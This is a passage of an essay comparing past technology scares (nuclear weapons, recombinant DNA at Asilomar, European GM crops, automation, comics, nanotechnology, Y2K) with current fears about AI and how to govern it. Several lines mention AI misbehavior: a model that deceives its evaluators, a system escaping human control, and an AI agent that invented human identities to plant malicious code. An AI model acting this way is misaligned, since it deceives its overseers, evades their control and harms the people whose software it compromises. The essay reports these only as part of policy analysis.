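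The two quick rules needed the consent of only one government, which already owned the bomb plants and licensed the reactors, while the test ban also needed a rival's consent. For AI, this suggests that tests before release could come fairly soon after an alarming event, but an agreement with China to slow down might take years even if the public in both countries wanted it.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

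*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that a precedent can be useful without being a model to copy, because it can also show what will fail or make a bold proposal thinkable. This is a reply to critics, who often object that the technologies are too different. The Baruch Plan shows both that a government can seriously offer to give up a monopoly and that rivals will reject any plan that locks in the leader's advantage. An American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead would face the same objection from China.

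After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. People who fear losing control of AI can point only to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage. The Franck committee was in a similar position in June 1945, before Hiroshima, and persuaded almost none of the decision-makers. But an event can lead to new rules without being a catastrophe. The Three Mile Island accident injured nobody, as far as anyone can tell, and it changed how every American reactor operates.

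Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in ownership. In 1946 the US government already owned the bomb plants, so Congress only had to decide which officials would run them. Private companies own frontier AI, sell it to millions of customers and can lobby against restrictions. In this respect AI is closer to reactors than to bombs, and Hatz finds the works on reactor safety among the more optimistic in the review. Some of these writers want AI companies to have to show that a system is safe, as nuclear developers must to get a license, instead of regulators having to prove that it is dangerous. Others want AI companies to report accidents and near misses.

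Detection matters even more for a treaty. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from another continent, but none can detect when a company trains a dangerous model. The 1963 test ban treaty covered only tests that each side could detect for itself, and testing promptly moved underground. An AI treaty would probably shift activity in a similar way. If it limited only the largest data centers, which satellites can see, developers would put more effort into smaller sites and more efficient training methods.

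The usual answer to this problem is to control scarce materials. The Franck committee suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of it, and several works in Hatz's review propose doing the same with the advanced chips that AI needs, since few companies can make them. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be copied at almost no cost, and it can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

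Finally, a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little from more warheads, which eventually made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being worth having. If they are right, the leading countries will find it harder to agree that they have enough.

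## Fear of genetic engineering

Unlike nuclear technology, which began as a government secret, genetic engineering began in ordinary university laboratories, and the biologists doing the work were the first to call for a halt. It has set off two scares with very different results. In the 1970s many Americans feared experiments on bacteria, and the resulting rules loosened within a few years. In the 1990s Europeans turned against genetically modified crops, which European farmers still hardly grow.

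### What the experiments did

Biologists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By the early 1970s they could cut DNA at particular sequences with restriction enzymes and join the pieces with ligases, tools that Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* compares to scissors and Scotch tape. One restriction enzyme, from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco, leaves short loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever species it comes from. In 1973 Boyer, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and their colleagues used it to join frog DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a billion descendants after fifteen hours, so a biologist could grow as many copies of a gene as an experiment needed.

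This multiplication also worried people. *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can pass plasmids to other bacteria. They feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a germ that antibiotics could not kill, or one that made a poison or caused cancer. Most laboratories used a strain called K-12, which biologists believed was too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but it might still pass on its new genes before it died.

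Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. At a course on Long Island in June 1971, his student Janet Mertz described a plan to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. An instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg, who consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how casually biologists handled microbes at the time. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many newcomers had trained as chemists and had little experience with germs.

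### The letter of July 1974

At a conference in June 1973, after Boyer described the new enzyme, someone remarked, "Well, now we can put together any DNAs we want to." The participants decided to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, though only a slim majority wanted to make the request public. The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group the following April. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that some members of the group thought even suggesting a moratorium infringed on scientists' freedom to choose their own experiments.

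On July 26, the group, joined by Boyer, Cohen and others, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiments. One was giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also called for the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

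As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. One company shipped its restriction enzymes with a printed notice that buyers must not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the same work.

This letter described the two kinds of experiment specifically enough for a biologist to know whether to stop, unlike the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI.

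### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Of the 153 people who came, 133 were molecular biologists, 16 were journalists and four were lawyers. The biologists soon began to argue. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions under discussion. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would become law. On the third evening a law professor explained how a court might hold scientists liable for an accident, and mentioned that the Department of Labor might have the power to regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened the scientists' resolve to reach an agreement of their own.

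Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone proposed ranking experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the rank. People who could not agree on whether "recombinant DNA" was dangerous could agree that some experiments were more dangerous than others. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, championed a second idea, which was to breed bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

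| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking up liquids by mouth, cabinets to contain mist |
| Moderate | Putting monkey DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
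| High | Work that could make an organism severely harmful | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

They still wanted biologists to defer some experiments altogether, including those that used genes from highly dangerous germs or grew potentially harmful products in more than ten liters of culture. On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands, and only four or five people opposed the statement, among them Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

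### From guidelines to city hall

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day, but permanent rules took sixteen months. A draft from the summer of 1975 was looser than the statement, and 48 biologists signed a protest, so the committee tightened it. The final guidelines, announced in June 1976, combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

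The committee wanted both weakened bacteria and physical containment because weakened bacteria protected people well only against small accidents. A dense culture of *E. coli* holds roughly a billion cells per milliliter. If someone spilled one milliliter of the weakened bacteria, about ten cells would survive, but a spill of ten liters would leave about 100,000. Guarding against large spills therefore also required small volumes and sealed rooms.

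On the evening of the announcement, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers, 2023) reports that Vellucci warned of "monsters" and asked whether this was the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream. The city appointed a review board, mostly of residents with no expertise in the field, and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. The board met twice a week through the autumn, questioned the scientists and listened to both sides. In February 1977 the city council adopted an ordinance that allowed the research but went beyond the federal guidelines, requiring a local biohazards committee and regular inspections. *Issues in Science and Technology* notes that Cambridge then became a center of the biotechnology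 industry. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the rules evidently did not drive those companies away.

Congress considered several bills at about the same time, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to regulate the work. None passed, partly because members disagreed and partly because scientists lobbied to keep the matter with the NIH. The National Library of Medicine's history states that no federal, state or local proposal became law, but Cambridge did pass one.

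By then the evidence had begun to favor the optimists. At workshops in 1977 and 1978, experts on infection concluded that biologists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ, even on purpose. The NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and kept relaxing them afterward. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that most such experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

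*Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) concludes that the people who had seen no risk at all were right, since hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health. For ordinary work with *E. coli* K-12, the scare was a false alarm. But biologists did those experiments under rules, and the record doesn't show that the experiments they deferred were safe. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice, had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated animals. The fear of engineering a deadlier germ by accident was reasonable, though biologists in 1974 could not tell which experiments warranted that fear.

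### Why biologists could stop

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 had unusual advantages. Only a few groups had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew one another. Most depended on funding from the NIH, which could withdraw it but had no legal power to regulate science. If everyone stopped together, nobody would lose a discovery to a rival. A delay of some months also cost little money, because nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA.

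The scientists were already losing the advantage of having few commercial interests when they met. In November 1974, with the moratorium in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. In April 1976 Boyer and an investor founded Genentech, which soon had bacteria making human insulin. If Pollack had telephoned Berg five years later, some of the letter's signers would have had to consider shareholders. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. The government partly closed this gap through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which announced that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines.

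### What Asilomar left out

Science for the People sent the meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed it. The organizers had invited one of the letter's signers, the Harvard biologist Jonathan Beckwith, but when he could not come they refused to let a younger member of the group take his place. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told participants at the start that biological weapons were off the agenda. Commercial uses also got little attention, although companies such as Merck and General Electric sent scientists. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that many participants were excited by the prospect of new drugs and terrified of creating new diseases.

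Berg and Singer reply that they narrowed the agenda deliberately, because time was short and the other issues were speculative. Berg adds that the meeting had to settle the urgent question of whether the planned experiments were safe. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since 150 people who could barely agree on laboratory precautions would not have settled the ethics of altering human beings in four days. But weapons and commerce were closer than Berg and Singer suggest. Genentech opened fourteen months after the meeting. The Soviet Union, which had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, was secretly setting up a program to develop them with the new techniques. Western biologists could not have known this, and laboratory safety rules would not have stopped it.

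In February 2025, some 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The program included weapons, AI and the release of engineered organisms into the wild. The participants did not agree on common rules, and working groups wrote separate appeals instead. The range of subjects and interests made a single agreement like that of 1975 hardly possible.

### Europe turns against modified crops

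By the mid-1990s seed companies were selling crops with genes from other species. Most survived a weedkiller or made their own insecticide, so the benefits went to farmers and seed companies, and shoppers saw little difference in price or taste. European environmental groups had warned about such crops since the 1980s but had attracted little attention.

For years the British government assured people that beef from cattle with mad cow disease was safe to eat. In March 1996 it announced that a fatal new brain disease in young people was probably linked to the beef. This gave Europeans a good reason to distrust officials who vouched for their food, although mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Genetically modified crops reached Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition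 to modified food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain, according to Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize? Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* (2023).

Shoppers then heard from a scientist that the food itself might be harmful. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that genetically modified potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, judged the experiments too flawed to support any conclusion. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published part of the work anyway. To people who already distrusted official assurances, it looked as if Pusztai had been punished for telling the truth.

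Campaigners pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified ingredients. Iceland, a British chain, did so in March 1998, and other major chains and food makers followed by the spring of 1999. A shop might give in even if most of its customers did not care, because losing the few who did could cost it more than the ingredients saved. Other activists destroyed test fields, often secretly and at night. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

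Several governments had already banned particular crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. In June 1999 five of them declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules, which the EU's voting system allowed a minority to do. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Laws adopted in 2003 required companies to trace genetically modified ingredients through the food chain and to label any food in which more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient was genetically modified.

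The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that Europe had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments, but it did not rule on whether the crops were safe. The decision changed little on farms. In 2018 European farmers grew modified crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

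The fear that genetically modified food would poison people looks like a false alarm. The US National Academies found in 2016 that people who ate it were no less healthy than those who did not. Some other worries were better founded. Weeds in many American fields have become resistant to the weedkiller that modified crops were designed to survive, and a few companies now sell most of the world's seed.

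### Why Americans reacted differently

In 1986 the US government decided to regulate genetically modified organisms under existing laws, based on a product's characteristics rather than how it was made. In 1992 the FDA announced that most modified foods would need no special approval. Farmers were growing the crops on a large scale before most shoppers had heard of them. A federal agency's decision applied across the whole country, whereas European campaigners could lobby a dozen governments and needed to persuade only a few.

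Public trust in regulators also mattered. The United States did not find a cow with mad cow disease until December 2003, but it had a scare about modified food in September 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a type of corn approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but there was no broad public backlash, and Congress did not require labels on modified food until 2016. A shocking event apparently has much less effect where people still trust the regulator and no state can block a national approval.

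### Europe loosens its rules

Newer methods such as CRISPR, which can change a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often leave no foreign gene behind. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the law on modified crops still covered plants made this way. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament approved separate rules for them. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that plants will no longer need the full approval process if they have only a few changes, of kinds that ordinary breeding could have produced. Their seed bags must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Plants with more complex changes stay under the old rules, as do plants made to survive weedkiller or produce a known insecticide. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

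The European Commission notes that the regulation entered into force in July 2026 but will apply only from July 17, 2028, so the old rules still govern these plants. According to AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026), campaign groups call the change backdoor deregulation. It does not relax the rules for crops with genes from unrelated species, which started the dispute.

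### Why one set of rules outlived the other

| | Recombinant DNA | Modified crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Biologists doing the experiments | Environmental groups and Green parties |
| What spread it | The 1974 letter, without any accident | Mad cow disease, Dolly and Pusztai's claims |
| Who resisted | Some biologists, and later many who feared a law | Seed companies and the US government |
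| What rule, how soon | A moratorium at once, federal guidelines in two years | National bans in a year, a halt to approvals in about three, labeling laws in seven |
| Did it last | Strict rules for under four years, much looser ones since | Yes, with an exception for some gene-edited plants from 2028 |

Europe's rules lasted longer than the NIH's as much because of procedure as because of fear. The NIH wrote its guidelines so that it could revise them, and the scientists who had asked for them were willing to say that they had overestimated the danger. Europe put its rules into legislation, which new findings do not change by themselves. Ten years will have passed between the court's ruling on gene-edited plants and the day the new rules apply. The groups that had campaigned for Europe's rules also had objections that feeding experiments could not resolve, such as dislike of large seed companies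 or a belief that mixing species is wrong. Berg thought for similar reasons that a meeting like Asilomar would fail on modified crops, where money and deeply held values were at stake and opponents had already organized.

### What the two cases suggest about AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the 1975 meeting was held. They endorsed 23 principles but did not ask anyone to stop work. The conditions of 1975 were harder to reproduce than the setting. Rogers, who covered the original meeting as a journalist, points out that much AI research takes place in private companies, which are harder to regulate than universities. No single agency can control AI research by withholding funding, though the few companies that make advanced chips might serve as a similar point of control if governments required it.

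Biologists could also test their main fear safely, by checking whether K-12 survived in the gut. AI researchers can test for warning signs, such as a model that deceives its evaluators, but they cannot let a system try to take over the world to see whether it succeeds. No one has yet built a highly capable model that cannot function outside the laboratory, which would be the equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria. Rogers takes comfort that genetics proved harder than anyone expected in the 1970s, and thinks AI may too. AI has since advanced much faster than this comparison suggested.

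Harrison studied the European revolt to learn whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI. The work took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians. Harrison, who discloses having joined AI protests, concludes that a pause is possible but would be hard to win soon. Small groups of protesters in Europe had defeated a rich industry without any disaster to point to. But they had allies in government, whereas hardly any politician supported an AI pause in 2023. Harrison advises campaigners to talk less about probabilities of extinction and more about injustice, to seek allies such as artists, and to leave chip factories alone.

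The case shows that protesters can hold back a profitable technology, but one success cannot show how often they win. A companion study, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), covers other cases, but Harrison spent only two to four hours on each. The protesters' success also doesn't show that they were right. When a reader objected that Europe's restrictions had been a mistake, Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated the crops but said the case for worrying about AI was stronger.

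Harrison strongly emphasizes "trigger events" such as the mad cow crisis. In Europe the events, the campaigns and the hostile coverage all came within about three years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed, and StarLink shows that such an event doesn't always cause a revolt. The alarm of September 2026 was a trigger event by any reasonable definition, yet Quinnipiac found Americans about as negative about AI afterward as in March, though they had less room to change their minds than Europeans did in 1996.

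In 2023, Harrison thought that AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had. That judgment is now out of date, because by 2025 investors and AI executives had committed more than $100 million to a single political fund. However, the heads of several AI companies now say they want to slow down, an offer that nobody at Monsanto, the leading seller of modified seeds, ever made to protesters.

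Harrison doubts that consumer pressure would work on AI, and the supermarket example supports this. A shop could replace modified soy with ordinary soy at little cost, but a business that gives up a leading AI model has no equally good substitute that wouldn't raise the same objection. The closest American parallel to Europe's national bans is probably the power of towns to refuse data centers, which gives opponents many places to try. But a company refused in one town can build in another, whereas Europe's refusal closed a whole market to seed companies.

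The most serious difference is that national restrictions would protect people less fully from AI than they did from modified food. Europe stopped approving modified crops for its own market, while American farmers went on planting them. This was enough to protect Europeans who were afraid of eating modified food, because a country can control what its shops sell. A country that banned frontier AI could similarly protect its illustrators' jobs, but it would still be exposed to a system that escaped human control elsewhere.

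## Scares that faded and what they imply about AI

Most technology scares end sooner than the European argument over genetically modified crops, which has lasted thirty years. People who doubt the warnings about AI often point to scares that ended and expect this one to end too. But those cases have different implications for AI depending on why the fear faded. Sometimes the danger was never real, but in other cases people may have dealt with it in time, or the technology may have failed to arrive.

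### Automation in the 1960s

Norbert Wiener worried about jobs as well as control. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he predicted that automatic factories would cause unemployment bad enough to make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". The fear spread when recessions pushed American unemployment above 7 percent in 1958 and 1961. In 1962 Congress passed a law to retrain workers whose skills machines had made obsolete. On March 9, 1964, President Johnson asked Congress for a national commission on automation (*Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*).

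Thirteen days later, 26 writers, academics and activists calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent Johnson the best-known statement of the fear. The signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the chemist Linus Pauling and the student leader Tom Hayden. Their three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They argued that people get their income from jobs, so if machines do the work, people cannot afford what the machines make.

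As evidence, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. By its count, private industry's own efforts created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. The committee thought automation could end poverty and did not want to stop it. It wanted a guaranteed income for everyone, large public works, and government licensing to regulate how fast automation spread.

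Johnson's economic advisers thought the real problem was weak demand. Unemployment rises when output grows more slowly than productivity and the workforce combined. The committee itself estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year, or about 5 percent, to keep unemployment from rising. After a large tax cut in 1964 and then rising spending on the Vietnam War, the economy grew by about 6 percent a year. Unemployment fell from about 5.0 percent when Congress created the commission in August 1964 to 3.8 percent when the commission reported in February 1966 (Conversable Economist, 2014).

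*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the government had appointed the commission to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". The report still recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find work, but Congress adopted neither at the time.

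The warning of mass unemployment was a false alarm for the country as a whole, at least in that century. But the committee was right that the burden was uneven. It noted that Black unemployment was regularly more than twice white unemployment, and a gap of about that size lasted for decades after the overall rate had fallen.

### Comic books and video games

Fredric Wertham, a New York psychiatrist who treated troubled children, blamed comic books for much juvenile crime in *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954). He argued that society should act like a gardener who sprays the whole field against pests instead of looking for a fault in each sick plant. A Senate subcommittee held hearings that spring, where the publisher William Gaines said that a horror cover showing a severed head was in good taste.

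Publishers adopted the Comics Code in October 1954 to head off a law. It banned vampires, kept the word "horror" out of titles and required good to triumph over evil. Many wholesalers refused comics without the code's seal, and Gaines dropped his horror titles. The last big publishers kept the code until 2011, by which time parents had also worried about television, video games and the internet. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics who examined Wertham's papers, reported in 2012 that he had altered and combined his patients' stories to strengthen his case.

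The pattern repeated with video games. In December 1993, senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. Within a year, the industry set up a rating board, which still rates games. California later banned the sale of violent games to children, but the Supreme Court struck the law down in 2011, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. Youth violence in the United States fell steeply after the mid-1990s while game sales grew. Other causes of the decline may have hidden a small effect of the games, but a large effect is hard to believe.

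In both cases the industry regulated itself because it feared something worse from Congress. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) rejects the fear of extinction but also doubts that AI companies can regulate themselves, because most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that can do the public relatively little harm. If the game ratings board misjudges a game, for example, a child sees something unsuitable, and the board can correct the rating.

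### Nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986) the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, a single machine would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings in ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of material and energy first. People called the result "grey goo".

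The idea reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and intelligent robots because the products of all three might copy themselves, multiplying a single mistake. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. A thriller by Michael Crichton and remarks by Prince Charles kept the subject in the news, and a Canadian campaign group called for a moratorium. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, replied that Drexler's machines could not work because their "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms.

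The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no sign that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. It paid far more attention to loose nanoparticles, tiny grains already used in sunscreen, because a material may be more toxic in that form than in larger pieces. In 2009 the EU required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials and report them to the authorities. The scare over self-replicating machines thus helped produce a modest, lasting rule addressing a different danger.

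Fear of grey goo faded because nobody built the self-replicating nanomachines, so nobody has tested whether they would be dangerous. Bill Joy's essay also warned about intelligent robots, much as people now warn about losing control of AI, so it cannot fairly count as a refuted prediction.

### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, but a year later it would get 00 − 65 = −65. A pension system might then stop a payment or crash. Programmers could fix this by storing all four digits or by adding a rule, for example that 00 to 29 meant 2000 to 2029. The hard part was finding every date in millions of lines of old code.

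Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, warned about the Y2K bug in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000". Many managers delayed paying for repairs that would bring in no revenue, but tests persuaded some of them. When Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to the end of 1999, the security system blocked everyone from entering or leaving. Estimates of worldwide spending on the problem range from $300 billion to $600 billion. Congress passed laws in 1998 and 1999 to encourage companies to share information and to limit lawsuits, but these were needed only briefly.

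Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. The United States lost data from some spy satellites for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Sceptics said the money spent on repairs had been wasted, since Italy, Russia and South Korea had started late and spent much less, yet had few failures. Defenders replied that these countries depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that American and British firms had already made to products sold worldwide.

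The comparison between countries is good evidence against the predictions of long blackouts and empty shops, and it suggests that much of the later spending achieved little. But it does not show that the bug was harmless, because engineers had watched systems fail in tests. Repairs prevented many failures, though some people greatly exaggerated what would have happened without them. The bug also had a fixed date, which made it easier to organize against than a danger that might come in two years or in fifty.

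| | Automation | Comics and games | Nanotechnology | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | Wiener, unions and social critics | A psychiatrist, parents and senators | Drexler and Joy, then campaigners | Programmers and consultants |
| What spread it | Two recessions | A book, hearings and bloodier games | Joy's essay, without any accident | A fixed date and failed tests |
| Who resisted | Employers and many economists | Publishers and game makers | Scientists such as Smalley | Managers who disliked the cost |
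| What rule, how soon | Retraining in 1962, a commission in 1964 | Self-regulation within a year of each set of hearings | Rules on nanoparticles after nine years | Two temporary laws after five and six years |
| Did it last | Retraining did, under other names | The Comics Code until 2011, game ratings still | Yes | No, and it did not need to |

### Two theories of recurring panic

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a four-stage cycle. First, a new technology becomes popular and people blame it for an existing problem, such as youth crime. Politicians then promise to act but hand the question to scientists. The scientists start from nothing because they have no general theory from studying the previous technology. Before they can give a useful answer, a newer technology arrives, people start worrying about that instead, and the cycle begins again.

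In 1941, the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Researchers later asked about addiction to comics, video games and social media. Orben's main cases, which also include television, all concern young people's use of media. The parents, doctors and politicians who raised the alarm seldom thought the new medium would harm them too.

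The cycle therefore fits the worry about teenagers and chatbots well, but not the fear of losing control of AI. Many who voice that fear build the technology and expect to be among its victims. Orben also accepts that some fears about technology may be true, but complains that research is too slow to tell which. She thinks someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too much to change it easily. She advises acting on incomplete evidence, watching the results and correcting mistakes, so the cycle is a poor argument for waiting.

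*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) divides the public reaction to a new technology into four stages: Trusting Beginnings, Rising Panic, Deflating Fears and Moving On. In its account, critics and journalists spread fear of a new tool until it reaches a "height of hysteria", then the public gets used to the tool and the critics find something else to worry about. The paper bases this pattern on printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Newspapers in the 1920s blamed jazz for suicides and murders, and one German physician blamed it for tooth decay. The paper, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation, advises lawmakers to pass no laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

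But nobody can know in advance that a fear will reach the last stage, because Grady and Castro define that stage by the fear having come to nothing. Asbestos and leaded gasoline went roughly the other way, with decades of trust followed by well-founded alarm. That alarm has not faded, so lawmakers would have been wrong to wait it out. Some of the fears Grady and Castro cite also had a basis. They dismiss musicians' fear of recordings because live music survived, but sound films put about 20,000 American theater musicians out of work within a few years. They also concede that "society and markets often adapted to mitigate risks", which is a reason to keep adapting.

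Grady and Castro's theory predicts that fear of AI will fall as people use it more. So far it has not. Pew's measure of concern has stayed flat since 2023 while chatbots have spread. Grady and Castro also assured readers that any disinformation would come from people using chatbots, not from AI agents, but an agent has since invented human identities to plant malicious code.

Grady and Castro give little credit to insiders who warn about technology, calling some of them "Prodigal Tech Bros" and pointing out that fear attracts donations. The science writer Philip Ball argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He adds in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself has imposed the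 extinction story on everyone else.

Insiders have interests of their own, and Wiener's forecast shows that a founder of a field can misjudge its effects. But some earlier warnings from makers were accurate. The physicists who built the bomb correctly predicted an arms race, and programmers were right about the year 2000 bug, though some exaggerated its consequences. The biologists of 1974 overestimated the danger of ordinary gene splicing. Five or six cases are too few to estimate how often such warnings come true, but they are a better comparison for the warnings from AI companies than the scare over jazz.

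### The argument from false alarms

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank on international security, treats fear of AI as the latest of many panics, all of them mistaken. It cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, although obesity became the larger problem. But plant breeders and governments, alarmed by the same forecasts, helped prevent the famines by spreading new varieties of wheat and rice. And some past alarms, such as the one about asbestos, were correct.

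The argument can be made more carefully without that claim. Experts and writers have often predicted catastrophe, and have usually been wrong about its scale or date. People also have reasons to sound the alarm even when there is no danger, since alarm sells newspapers, attracts donations and makes politicians look protective. If harmless technologies set off alarms almost as often as dangerous ones do, an alarm is very weak evidence of danger. Alarmists always have reasons why their case is different, and those reasons usually sound good at the time. We should therefore start by assuming that a new alarm is probably false, and change our minds only if there is direct evidence of the danger.

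The best examples come from Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that people exaggerate threats to national security, because his concern catastrophe rather than children's entertainment. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, largely because of poison gas, but armies hardly used gas in that war. Serious people then expected a nuclear war, but the Cold War ended almost without a shot. People went on to worry about the rise of Japan and later China, then terrorism, and now AI. Mueller adds that today's alarmists hedge more than their predecessors. If they give humanity a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade and everyone survives, they can say they were "90 percent right".

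This is a fair complaint about any single forecast. If one expert puts the risk for the decade at 10 percent, another puts it at 0.1 percent, and we initially consider them equally likely to be right, humanity's survival lowers the first expert's chance of being right only from 50 to about 47 percent, because both thought survival likely. A long series of forecasts is more informative. If thirty unrelated dangers each carried a 10 percent risk, the chance of avoiding them all would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. With five dangers, roughly the number on Mueller's list, it would be 59 percent. His examples therefore discredit people who were certain of disaster, but not those who saw a one-in-ten chance of it.

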